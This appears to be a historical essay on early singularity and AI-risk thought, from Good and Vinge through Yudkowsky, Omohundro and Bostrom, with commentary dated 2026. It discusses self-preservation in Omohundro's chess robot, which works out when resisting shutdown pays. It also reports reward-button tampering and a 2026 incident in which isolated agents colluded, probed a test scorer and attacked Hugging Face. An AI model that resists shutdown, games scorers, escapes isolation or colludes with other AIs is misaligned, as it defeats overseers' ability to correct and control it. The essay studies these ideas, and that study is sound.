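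Yudkowsky took his remedy from civil engineering. An engineer can choose a bridge design that will predictably carry 30 tons, even though she cannot predict whether an arbitrary heap of steel would. He wanted AI researchers to choose designs whose behavior they could predict. He feared they would instead combine methods that happened to work, without knowing why, and trust that the result would be friendly.

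### The chess robot that resists being switched off

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", or tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, even if others need them, because they would help it win more games.

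Suppose the robot can expect to win another 1,000 games, but its operators want to switch it off for good. If it lets them, it will win no more games. Resisting with only a 1% chance of success would win it ten games on average, so it should resist. If they only want to inspect it for a day, and it would miss out on ten wins, cooperating would still win it 990 games. Resisting is then better only if its chance of success is above 99%. The robot therefore submits to inspections while it is weak and may refuse them once it is strong, even though its goal is the same.

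Omohundro also expected the robot to guard its goal, for much the same reason as Bostrom. He added an argument from economics to explain why such machines would come to have clear goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving round in circles, using up fuel and gaining nothing. A machine that could rewrite itself would remove inconsistencies like this where doing so took few resources. Eventually it would behave as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

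Consistency alone does not give a machine a reason to protect itself. A perfectly consistent machine could have the sole goal of obeying its latest instruction, and it would then have no reason to resist an instruction to shut down. Self-protection follows from goals about the future state of the world that the machine can serve better by continuing to exist, and many useful goals are like this.

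LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two other exceptions, an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that destroys itself to make way for a more capable AI with the same goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) mentioned another exception, that a machine in a conflict might deliberately change its goals. If it came to value revenge for its own sake, and could show its rivals that it did, they would be less likely to attack it.

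Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) reads Omohundro's paper as a warning about even simple chess algorithms. This is a little unfair, because he was writing about sufficiently advanced systems, and an ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves and has no information about its power supply. But he invited the reading by using a chess robot as an example and by saying that every system at the conference would develop the same way once it was powerful enough.

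The talk also covers the reward-button problem. If the robot's goal is to increase the register that counts its wins, it can stop playing and raise the number directly. Omohundro's solution was to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This would deal with the win counter but not with the smiley faces, because those are in the world. Designers would also have to specify what counts as a win without relying on a measurement the machine could tamper with.

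### The case against deciding in advance

Critics could reply that nobody can specify goals for a machine that nobody knows how to build. Much of the early work does look premature. Burden et al. (2023) describe most pre-2000 thought about human-level AI and how to give it the right goals as extremely speculative. Yudkowsky opened his 2004 paper by joking that it should not become badly out of date until late June, then added that it had become so in two days.

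Omohundro argued that every system that pursues a goal would face the same pressures, whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. This defends his warning well, but it does not explain what to write in the program. The early proposals were most detailed on that question, and that part of them has aged worst.

A more practical objection is that engineers normally fix errors as they find them. Nobody designed a safe aeroplane before the first flight, and aeroplanes became safe because investigators studied the crashes. Designers could learn in the same way from a machine that went badly wrong while its ability was still low. This works only if errors appear while people can still correct them. In the examples of the reward button and the chess robot, the errors might appear too late, because each machine behaves well until it is strong enough to gain by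 behaving badly. This problem matters much less if ability rises slowly, because a machine that has only just become strong enough to resist might also be easy to catch.

The remaining objection is that many machines would keep one another in check. In the 1998 exchange, Brin attributed science, democracy and markets to people holding one another accountable, and one might hope that machines would do the same. Good had hoped for a single world machine rather than several.

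Brin's mechanism works among people because they want different things and can expose one another's mistakes. Machines from rival companies might check one another in the same way. But thousands of copies of one model have the same faults and may have little reason to restrain one another, so the number of machines matters less than how much they differ. Even machines with different goals might cooperate at people's expense if none of them cared about people.

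### Trained systems in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 do not have the explicit top goal that Bostrom recommended. Developers train a neural network to predict text, then adjust it with examples and with rewards for good answers or completed tasks. They can write down how they want it to behave, but nothing in the program forces it to consult that document. Training produces tendencies spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can read these directly as a goal.

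This weakens Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its top goal, since he applied it only to machines that clearly have one. For the same reason, designers whose machines happen to have good tendencies cannot rely on the argument for reassurance. Yudkowsky's fear that people would build systems without knowing why they work has proved justified. Yet in the same chapter he discussed the old belief that neural networks trained with backpropagation would become intelligent, and compared it to alchemy. He underestimated the method, as Bostrom had in 1998.

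Language models have also made one part of Friendly AI look easier than it did in 2001. They can usually explain what a badly worded request was meant to achieve, and why nobody would want the solar system turned into computers. Whether they act on that understanding depends on their training. Training that rewards completed tasks brings back a milder form of the reward-button problem, because the system may learn to do whatever raises the score.

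The most relevant case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's independent investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. This fits Omohundro's expectation that a capable system will treat barriers as problems to solve. It also counts against relying on many machines to check one another, at least when they come from the same developer, since the other 500 or so did not prevent the attack.

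The incident does not show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, or that they would have defended one against retraining. Their interest in the scorer may have been a habit that training had rewarded and different training would remove. People also found the problem and responded, as those who prefer to fix errors along the way would expect, though not especially quickly. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. The week's delay did no lasting harm, but it could have been too long in the fast runaway that Vinge and Yudkowsky imagined.

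OpenAI later shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Developers evidently still cannot guarantee that a model will keep to its instructions, but they can sometimes detect such failures before release. OpenAI's decision also counts slightly against Vinge's claim that competition favours unrestricted machines, though it would be stronger evidence if a rival had already been selling a model that overstepped its limits.

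## What outcomes did they consider, and could anyone foresee them?

Choosing the first machine's goals makes sense only if people can roughly predict how it would act on them. Vinge seemed to deny that they could. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to predict what technology would do felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead but now found it only decades away. He also compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people.

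Vinge did not consistently treat the post-human era as unknowable. The same essay describes minds that merge, divide and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. Its subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and advice on surviving that era would be useless if it were completely unknowable.

### Insects, goldfish and people

In the messages of Finney and colleagues, Finney examined a similar comparison, between people and insects. Insects probably understand nothing, so he asked whether their built-in model of the world works well enough for their purposes. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, which is a good rule because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people throughout history without any idea of what a person is. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds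 without being able to follow their thoughts.

Simple rules like a butterfly's protect against only some dangers. A butterfly can dodge a net, but nothing in its behaviour protects it from a farmer ploughing up its meadow, which kills far more butterflies than any collector does. Natural selection also produced the insects' rules over many generations in which those with bad rules died. People would have to find good rules by thinking, perhaps at the first attempt.

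Hanson rejected the idea that no mind can understand one far more intelligent than itself. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. People have language, which lets them describe almost anything, and several of their sciences already deal with minds unlike ours. Even if understanding a superhuman mind required new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He added that groups of people already understand and manage things that no single person could.

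Sullivan went further and claimed that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind could, given enough time and data. He compared the two to computers with different amounts of memory, which can run the same kinds of program. But the time needed is a problem. If a plan has a million steps and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking it takes almost two years without sleep. In that time, a mind running a million times faster than ours would have had almost two million years to think. Hanson's claim is safer because he said only that people could understand such a mind in general terms. A summary of the plan might take an hour to read, though readers who cannot check the steps have to trust whoever wrote it.

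Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, the evidence made it very likely, though not certain, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. People can also rule some things out. Physics appears to forbid signals faster than light, and in 1982 researchers used quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. A superhuman machine would presumably face the same limits. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about the politics or economy of a world with such machines, since both are already hard to forecast.

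Bostrom raised a more practical objection. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of getting there to another. This is a serious problem for Vinge, who wanted people to choose the initial conditions carefully, but it does not prove that the world after the Singularity is knowable, since a discouraging belief can still be true. Bostrom also distinguished predicting what a mind will do from imagining what it is like to be that mind. People might never know how a vastly happier being feels and still predict correctly that it will try to stay happy.

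Vinge softened his position in his replies. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he argued only for a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and said that over the past five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He even described a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly easily. Most of what a human brain does happens outside awareness, and a superhuman mind might be similar. The part that made decisions might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because the rest of the system would sort through vast amounts of information for it. If the transition were slow, he thought, speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death". This mostly satisfied Hanson, who found the softer wording hard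 to object to and turned to the question of timing.

The softer claim is much more plausible, and it still allows some forecasts of outcomes. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that she will win without being able to predict her moves.

### Bostrom's track hypothesis

The beginner's prediction is easy because he knows what the grandmaster wants. Bostrom applied similar reasoning to the whole future in what he called the "track hypothesis". People would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence what they valued. With advanced enough technology, a superintelligence could then arrange matter throughout the space it had colonised to best serve its values. Bostrom thought of each plausible value as a track. Once on a track, events would continue to its end, the state of the world that contained as much as possible of what the superintelligence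 valued.

A forecaster using the hypothesis would list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, then work out what outcome each value would produce. If the value were pleasure, the outcome would be a universe with as much pleasure as matter can produce. Bostrom admitted that the forecaster still might not know what that universe would look like, because it could be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

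The hypothesis assumes that the machine gets the values its makers intended and keeps them. It also assumes that one set of values wins, or that the winners agree on a compromise and stick to it. Finally, it assumes that more matter would always serve those values better, which is not true of many people's values. Someone who wants to bring up her children, see her friends and otherwise be left alone does not need a galaxy's worth of matter, so a machine that served her faithfully might stop long before it had rearranged that much.

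Bostrom doubted that there would be several independent superintelligences competing with one another. If there were, he thought forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He had a different method for forecasting a world with a single dominant superintelligence, so forecasters would first have to know which kind of world to expect.

He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction hardly depends on the superintelligence's values, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. It fails only if the winning goal is modest or if the superintelligence sees some danger in expanding.

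### The outcomes

Few early writers considered the outcomes so systematically. Most described one or two that they found likely, attractive or frightening, while Vinge discussed nearly all of them at one time or another.

| Outcome | Who described it | What would cause it | Place for ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | An arms race, or a machine with the wrong goal | None |
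| Minor roles | Vinge | Superhuman minds have uses for human-level ones | Perhaps none, though minds like ours do narrow jobs |
| Benevolent machines | Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky | Designers give the machines good goals | Under protection, perhaps as masters in name |
| Merger or uploading | Moravec, Kurzweil, Vinge | People add machines to their brains or copy their brains into computers | They become superhuman or stay behind |
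| Coexistence | Nielsen, Moravec, Vinge | Machines want other places or resources | Life on Earth continues much as before |
| A "Surge" | More | Superhuman minds need money, partners and time | Partners in a faster economy |
| A long plateau | Stent, Vinge | Nobody manages to build a superhuman mind | Still in charge |

Some causes of extinction do not involve a hostile machine. Vinge repeated Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. Governments have always depended on people to work, fight and pay taxes. If machines did the work and the fighting, a selfish government would lose its main reason to keep its people alive.

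In 1998 Vinge also thought that people might well destroy themselves before they built any superhuman mind, because weapons of mass destruction could soon become very widely available. He thought this would explain Fermi's paradox better than the Singularity does. The paradox is that nobody has seen signs of other civilisations, although the universe seems to have had plenty of room and time for them. Self-destruction would explain why we see no signs, whereas superintelligent civilisations that spread as Bostrom expected should have been hard to miss. But we would also see no signs if intelligent life were extremely rare, so their absence is weak evidence about our own chances of survival.

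Vinge thought some outcomes might be more frightening than extinction. He asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds would have plenty of jobs for minds of roughly human ability, such as running a device or doing routine thinking inside a larger mind. Some might only process signals and be "more like whales than humans". Others might seem very human but be so devoted to one task that a doctor today would put them in a mental hospital. Perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, even if they were the closest thing to human beings left, so it is generous to call this outcome survival. It resembles Hanson's economy of uploads, except that Hanson's workers choose to be copied.

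Under benevolent machines, people could have almost anything they asked for. Vinge once suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the Singularity people might attain any goal they could state and measure objectively. (Nielsen's examples from physics persuaded him that there are exceptions.) He then asked what people would do next. He admitted that one of his own wishes might be to become a god like the machines, and if many people wished for the same thing, few ordinary people would soon be left to look after.

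Brin imagined machines that would refuse such a wish. In the sequel he was writing to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, cautious robots fear that people would be harmed by becoming something greater, and might work for thousands of years to prevent it. Those robots are also benevolent, and whether people would be better off with them depends on whether protecting someone includes protecting her from her own ambitions.

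### Becoming the machine

People who merged with machines would not need anyone to look after them. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time, while the patient stays awake. Kurzweil expected people to add machine intelligence to their own brains until the machine part did most of the thinking. Vinge thought uploading had the advantage of avoiding the objection most skeptics raise to thinking machines, that nobody could design one, because uploading only requires copying an existing mind.

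Vinge's best hope was that people would become their own successors, so that their memory of where they came from would soften any injustice. But *The Coming Technological Singularity* argues that even these people would have to keep growing to live forever, because a mind that never grows would be more like a repeating tape than a person after a few thousand years. Eventually they would have little in common with the people they had been at the start.

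Whether that is a loss depends on what a person is. Chislenko thought people should stop identifying with anything fixed and think of themselves as processes. This works well for gradual change, since most adults do not mourn the children they used to be, but less well when minds can copy and merge parts of themselves, because it may be unclear which process is the person.

Vinge tried to make such a world sound less alarming in a 1996 essay, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", which he attached to his replies. He argued that people fear evolution because the losers die, but that bacteria exchange genes so freely that losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Similarly, when companies compete, the knowledge of those that fail can survive elsewhere. Vinge imagined billions of connected minds that combine to solve an enormous problem and then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps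 of human size, with the losers still taking part. But a failed company's employees are still alive and can find other jobs, whereas if the minds themselves break up and merge, only their knowledge survives, with nobody outside them in the employees' position.

### Neighbours and plateaus

Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to run human affairs. Very intelligent beings may have no wish to rule, or no talent for it; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. People and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, because they dominate different things. Machines might similarly take over some niche that people do not use, leaving human life much as it was. Nielsen thought people might even harness the machines as they have harnessed the *Penicillium* fungus, although that relationship can also be seen as the fungus harnessing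 people.

Vinge liked the comparison and added his own possibilities. People might mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature. The best places for such minds might be far from Earth, such as the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might get stuck on Earth with us. He also mentioned Moravec's scenario of a slow transition, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while fierce competition goes on everywhere else.

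Comparing humans living alongside AGI to bacteria living alongside people is optimistic. Bacteria have done well because they are tiny, breed very fast, and can evolve resistance to drugs within a few years. Large, slow-breeding animals, which humans resemble more closely, have done much worse, usually because people wanted the same land. Moravec's arrangement avoids this problem only if the competitors in space leave the Earth alone. If they are as ruthless as he supposed, something has to keep them away, and people would not be strong enough to do it.

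More's "Surge" was less dramatic. He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower partners, so one advanced machine would make little difference compared with billions of people enhanced by technology.

The plateau is the only outcome in which no superhuman mind appears. Good had considered something like it in 1962. He thought that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope for an explosion in science and art would be "specially bred men and women", geniuses who might then find a way to remove the ceiling. Stent's golden age includes no such possibility. Vinge used a similar future in his fiction, where technical progress runs out after a few hundred years and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". He thought such a world would have ups and downs, including fallen civilisations, and joked that 10,000 years of old software was almost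 as intimidating as a superintelligence.

### What Vinge thought most likely

In September 1998, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff first, no Singularity second, and intelligence amplification and the gentle Metaman merger tied for third. He ranked these routes without saying what each would mean for ordinary people. A hard takeoff could lead to almost any outcome listed above the last two rows of the table. The plateau follows directly from no Singularity, and the two routes tied for third lead most naturally to a merger.

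Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a hard takeoff, in which society is transformed extremely fast. Second was a plateau, in which no transformation happens, and he ranked the gentler routes lower. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how much more likely he thought the takeoff was than the plateau. He continued to think about the plateau, and his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

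Metaman may also describe the present. Vinge recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience said that this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. Sullivan made a similar argument in the 1998 discussion, pointing out that companies already build things no one person can fully understand, such as a Boeing 747, and that their chief executives make decisions based on far more thinking than one brain could do. Sullivan concluded that direct links between brains would transform what it means to be an individual, but would change much less at larger scales. The argument is good evidence that people can live inside something more capable than themselves. But a company still depends on its employees' brains, and the outcomes that worried Vinge begin when it no longer does.

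### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Superhuman minds that did not depend on people would have no obvious reason to treat them well. Vinge remembered a principle of Good's that would give them one, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He was sure he had heard of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it, and it is not in Good's 1962 essay. He found only related work, on "metalaw" for dealing with extraterrestrials.

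Vinge called Good's rule wonderful and paradoxical, but said that most of his friends did not believe it because its "game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". Following the ordinary Golden Rule often benefits people because a neighbour can return a favour or an injury. Under Good's rule, the inferior is too weak to return either, and the superior who might do so was not involved. A machine that is kind to people therefore gives something up and gets nothing back from them.

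One reason for a superintelligence to treat humans well is that it may then hope for similar treatment from its own successor. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) calls this "recurprocity". Suppose a machine loses 1 unit by being kind to people and would gain 100 from good treatment by a later, stronger machine. Kindness then leaves it better off on average if it raises the chance of good treatment by more than one percentage point.

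It is unclear why the stronger machine should care. It gains nothing by rewarding the weaker one unless it hopes to impress a still stronger machine. If a machine knows it will never meet a superior, it has no such reason to be kind. The machine before it can work this out and has no reason to be kind either, and so on back to the machine that is deciding what to do with us. The argument therefore works only while every machine thinks it might meet something stronger. Bostrom's singleton could make itself the last in the chain by preventing any rival from arising, although it might still wonder about stronger civilisations elsewhere.

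The astronomer Carl Sagan called the opposite policy the "Tin Rule". As *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains, it tells people to follow the Golden Rule towards superiors and do as they like to inferiors. The risk is that the inferiors may become superiors and retaliate. This risk is small for a superhuman machine, because people are unlikely to overtake it. It is larger for people, because the machines they use now are weaker than them in many ways but may not stay that way.

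Vinge also suggested that if people managed to follow the rule, that might be some evidence that such kindness is plausible in this universe. The evidence would come from only one species, but it would at least show that minds with great power over others can be kind without getting anything in return. People's record is mixed. They spend money to save endangered species, but they also raise billions of farm animals in conditions they would hate themselves.

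### Would replacement be a loss?

Many of these disputes are about facts that events could settle, such as whether machines would want the land that people live on and whether engineers can master complex software. But part of the dispute over machine successors would remain even if everyone knew exactly what was going to happen.

Moravec saw robots as humanity's children and thought people should give them every advantage and eventually retire. Brin had some sympathy with this, writing that good parents want their children to be better than themselves, but he also hoped to design successors that would think of themselves as human. In 1998 Yudkowsky, who still trusted a superintelligence to find out what was right and do it, warned readers that if he had to choose between humanity and the Singularity, he would choose the Singularity. He admitted that this could be a fatal mistake if morality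 depends on the observer. At the other extreme, de Garis's Terrans would go to war to keep people from being replaced.

Even if they all foresaw the same future, in which the Earth is full of robots that compose music and study human history, and there are no human beings, Moravec might see the robots as humanity's successful children, while a Terran would see the aftermath of a massacre. They would probably first ask for more facts. Moravec's comparison would fail if the robots had killed the last people, because parents do not have to accept being murdered by their children. If the last people had instead died of old age after choosing to build robots rather than have babies, the Terran's charge would fail. They would also want to know whether the robots were conscious, because music would hardly be an inheritance if nobody could hear it.

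Even in the best case, where the robots were conscious and killed no one, some people would still think that something irreplaceable had been lost, as they might if a language died out because all its speakers had happily learned another. Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit into "the classical frame of good and evil", which is based on the idea of separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. He expected much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought, to survive. That would comfort someone who cares mainly about those things, but it would be little comfort to someone who cares about particular people, such as her own grandchildren.

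### The outcome they mostly missed

Most people who use AI in 2026 are customers, a situation that none of the outcomes in the table describes. Companies train language models on enormous quantities of human writing and sell them as general assistants, which are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. The early writers usually imagined a machine that stayed in a laboratory or a government building until it was intelligent enough to transform society. In Vinge's version, the researchers are surprised and protest that all their previous models were "catatonic".

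Good came closest to an exception. He thought people might have to settle for uninspired machines that could translate and write poetry, but he expected even these to transform scientific research. He also thought people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language if and only if machine translation became nearly perfect, since both depend on meaning. The two abilities did arrive at about the same time. But Good agreed with the linguist Margaret Masterman that translation would require researchers to analyze meaning deeply, whereas language models learned to translate from examples.

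Good was wrong to treat such machines as an alternative to the intelligence explosion. They came while machines were still improving quickly, and their makers now use them to do AI research.

Vinge also partly foresaw how people would use AI. In 1993 he wanted decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user, which is roughly how people work with an AI assistant. He saw this as a way to raise human intelligence, and did not foresee that the program would get much of its ability from human writing.

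In their dispute about goldfish, Vinge and Hanson were arguing about minds that might have no concepts in common with ours. A model trained on human writing, however, can discuss its answers in human terms and will simplify them for anyone who asks. This partly supports Hanson's view that people could follow a stronger mind if somebody explained it to them, though a model's explanation can be clear and still be a poor account of how it reached the answer.

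## Was this forecasting or faith, and whom did it influence?

The early writers wrote a lot about immortality, godlike minds and the end of the human era, but little about AI as something people would buy and use at work. To many readers this sounds more like religion than forecasting, and some of the first to say so were sympathetic to the idea of a singularity.

In the 1998 exchange, Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. People had sought a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, and in "techno-transcendentalism" they also sought it through knowledge and skill. Its followers tended to rely on one branch of science, and Brin's examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s. He noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which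 he called "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds".

Brin warned others about wishful thinking, but a few lines later he wrote that he thought a singularity highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people. That danger is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

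Sandberg was more worried about how the idea affected people's reasoning. In a passage that Broderick quoted, he complained that many discussions ended with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He compared this to believers who settle a question by saying "It is the Will of God". He also thought it made people feel helpless. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge said he enjoyed such speculation, but he didn't rebuke anybody.

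Yudkowsky's own writing is the best evidence for the charge of faith. He wrote that every intelligent species goes through a Singularity unless it dies out first, and he called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture". He argued that the Singularity is good because superintelligent machines would discover any rational objection to what they were doing, so evil ones would reform or shut themselves down. If they exterminated people, he reasoned, they would have reasons so compelling that the victims, given the same intelligence, would agree to die. No event could count against this argument for someone who accepts it, because even extermination would show only that the machines had a good reason.

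Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this, which he took as a reason to be careful. He noticed that Yudkowsky had presented the Singularity both as a "Good Thing" and as nearly inevitable, and thought the same combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. The combination is persuasive because someone who doubts that the change is good can be told that resistance is useless, and someone who doubts that it will happen has a reason to want it to. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". But he added that such a pair of claims is sometimes true, and that people would have to watch what happened.

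### Lanier's objection

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism". Jaron Lanier is a computer scientist who helped to pioneer virtual reality, and many of the people he criticised were his friends. He listed six of their beliefs:

- patterns of information are the best way to understand reality;
- people are nothing more than such patterns;
- subjective experience is unimportant or does not exist;
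- something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture;
- faster computers will bring better software as well as more of it;
- computers will soon overwhelm people and transform life on Earth, perhaps in about 2020.

Lanier called the last belief an eschatology, a religious doctrine about the end of the world. He thought it shared "a doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies.

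Lanier also had a technical objection, which he asked readers to judge separately from his philosophy. He argued that hardware was improving exponentially but software was not. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but indexing took all night. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and many programs need much more than twice as long to handle twice as much data. Large programs also fill up with old code that works badly with newer code. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots, and he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would be occupied with looking after bad software.

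This is a better criticism than the comparison with religion because events could prove it wrong, and to a large extent they have. Lanier made fun of colleagues who expected a neural network to grow so large and fast that it would rewrite its own operating system. No network has done quite that, but by 2026 very large networks were writing a great deal of software. Lanier had hedged slightly by saying that faster hardware would not be enough without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", of which deep learning may be one.

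His worry about predestination has held up better. He wrote that treating technology as autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because people then stop taking responsibility for it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that AI companies' talk of AGI gives AI "a veneer of inevitability" and governments an excuse to do nothing. Vinge's argument that bans must fail carries this risk. If every government believed it, none would attempt a ban, and his prediction would come true even if a ban could have worked.

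### The charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more historical criticism in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that favour enhancing people, building superhuman minds, settling space or giving great weight to the distant future. They trace the values behind much of the effort to build AGI to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

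The early texts give this some support. Brin listed eugenics among the movement's predecessors, and Good's fallback plan, if machines reached a limit, was to breed geniuses. But an idea's origins don't tell us whether it is true. Karl Pearson, who developed the standard measure of correlation, was a leading eugenicist, and the measure is still valid. Origins matter more in disputes about values, such as who decides which minds count as an improvement. Even there, a historian would have to trace particular decisions at a company back to eugenics to show that it shaped a present-day AI system.

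Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one like "AGI" for safety. Anyone who sells a general assistant does face this problem, because testers can check for the dangers they have thought of but cannot list everything customers will ask it to do.

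Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replied that Torres mistakes assumptions shared by people in a conversation for a creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little but share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice, such as that citizens should elect their leaders. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) likewise warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is. That risk is even greater with the early writers. Moravec wanted humanity to retire in favour of robots, while de Garis expected people to fight a war over that prospect.

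Brennan is less convincing on religion. Torres had called the bundle a secular religion that promises a heaven on Earth. Brennan answered that atheists have long found purpose in improving the world and that there is nothing sinister about it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Sandberg's complaint about people who had stopped asking questions.

### What the resemblance to religion shows

A forecast can sound like a prophecy and still be correct, but the resemblance should make us give less weight to how many people believe it. Suppose 80% of enthusiasts would accept the Singularity if the evidence for it were good, and 60% would accept it even if the evidence were bad. Learning that one of them accepts it then raises the odds that the evidence is good by only a third. This doesn't weaken the evidence itself, but we have to examine it ourselves.

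Chislenko suggested a bias unrelated to religion. He wrote that people pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak, and then all of history looks like preparation for it. They had watched population and then energy use until the growth of each slowed. They then turned to expansion into space, but dropped it for computers before it had time to slow. Vinge accepted that this happens but thought computers were a special case, because powerful computation might lead to superhuman intelligence, which nobody could say of energy or rockets. This is a fair answer if computing power and intelligence are linked in that way, but Chislenko doubted that they were. He wrote that if engineers could model the mind of a small insect, a million times more speed and memory would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

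Forecasting differs from faith in how the writer reaches a date. Defenders of the early writers can point out that they published dates, many of which have failed or could still fail, but religious groups have done this too. The preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by 1844, and some of his followers kept their faith when nothing happened. When the hardware that Moravec and Bostrom had predicted arrived without human-level AI, readers could see which part of the reasoning had to change, because the hardware estimate had been about right and the software was missing. Readers learned much less from Good's guess of 1978, because he had hardly explained it.

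The same writer could make both kinds of claim, so it is more useful to judge the claims one at a time.

| Writer | Claim | What would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | None by the end of 2030 | Open |
| Vinge, 1998 | As the Singularity develops, the best research groups will not be crippled by a shortage of skilled people | A runaway in which such shortages still hold them back | Open |
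| Lanier, 2000 | Computers will not become superintelligent engineers if software progresses as it has | Such engineers, without any new ideas about software | Open, but weaker than in 2000 |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with enough computing power, could build a superhuman AI scientist in five years | A serious attempt that failed | Nobody gave him the money to try |
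| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Every species that survives goes through a Singularity | An old civilisation that had not | Uncheckable in practice |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | The Singularity is good, whatever it does to people | Nothing | Uncheckable |

On 11 September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that Vinge's idea, "although correct", was "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws". If so, it is hard to see how he knew it was correct. He also wrote that reading it had "transformed my life". But he proposed a good remedy, which was to debate specific models with "challengeable assumptions" about such things as how long Moore's law would last and how a particular AI design would develop.

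Several of the writers also changed their minds. Vinge softened his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, and Yudkowsky stopped trusting superintelligence to be good. Yudkowsky's change is more impressive because he came to fear something he had longed for. But he was persuaded by argument rather than any new observation, and he still believed that superhuman machines were coming.

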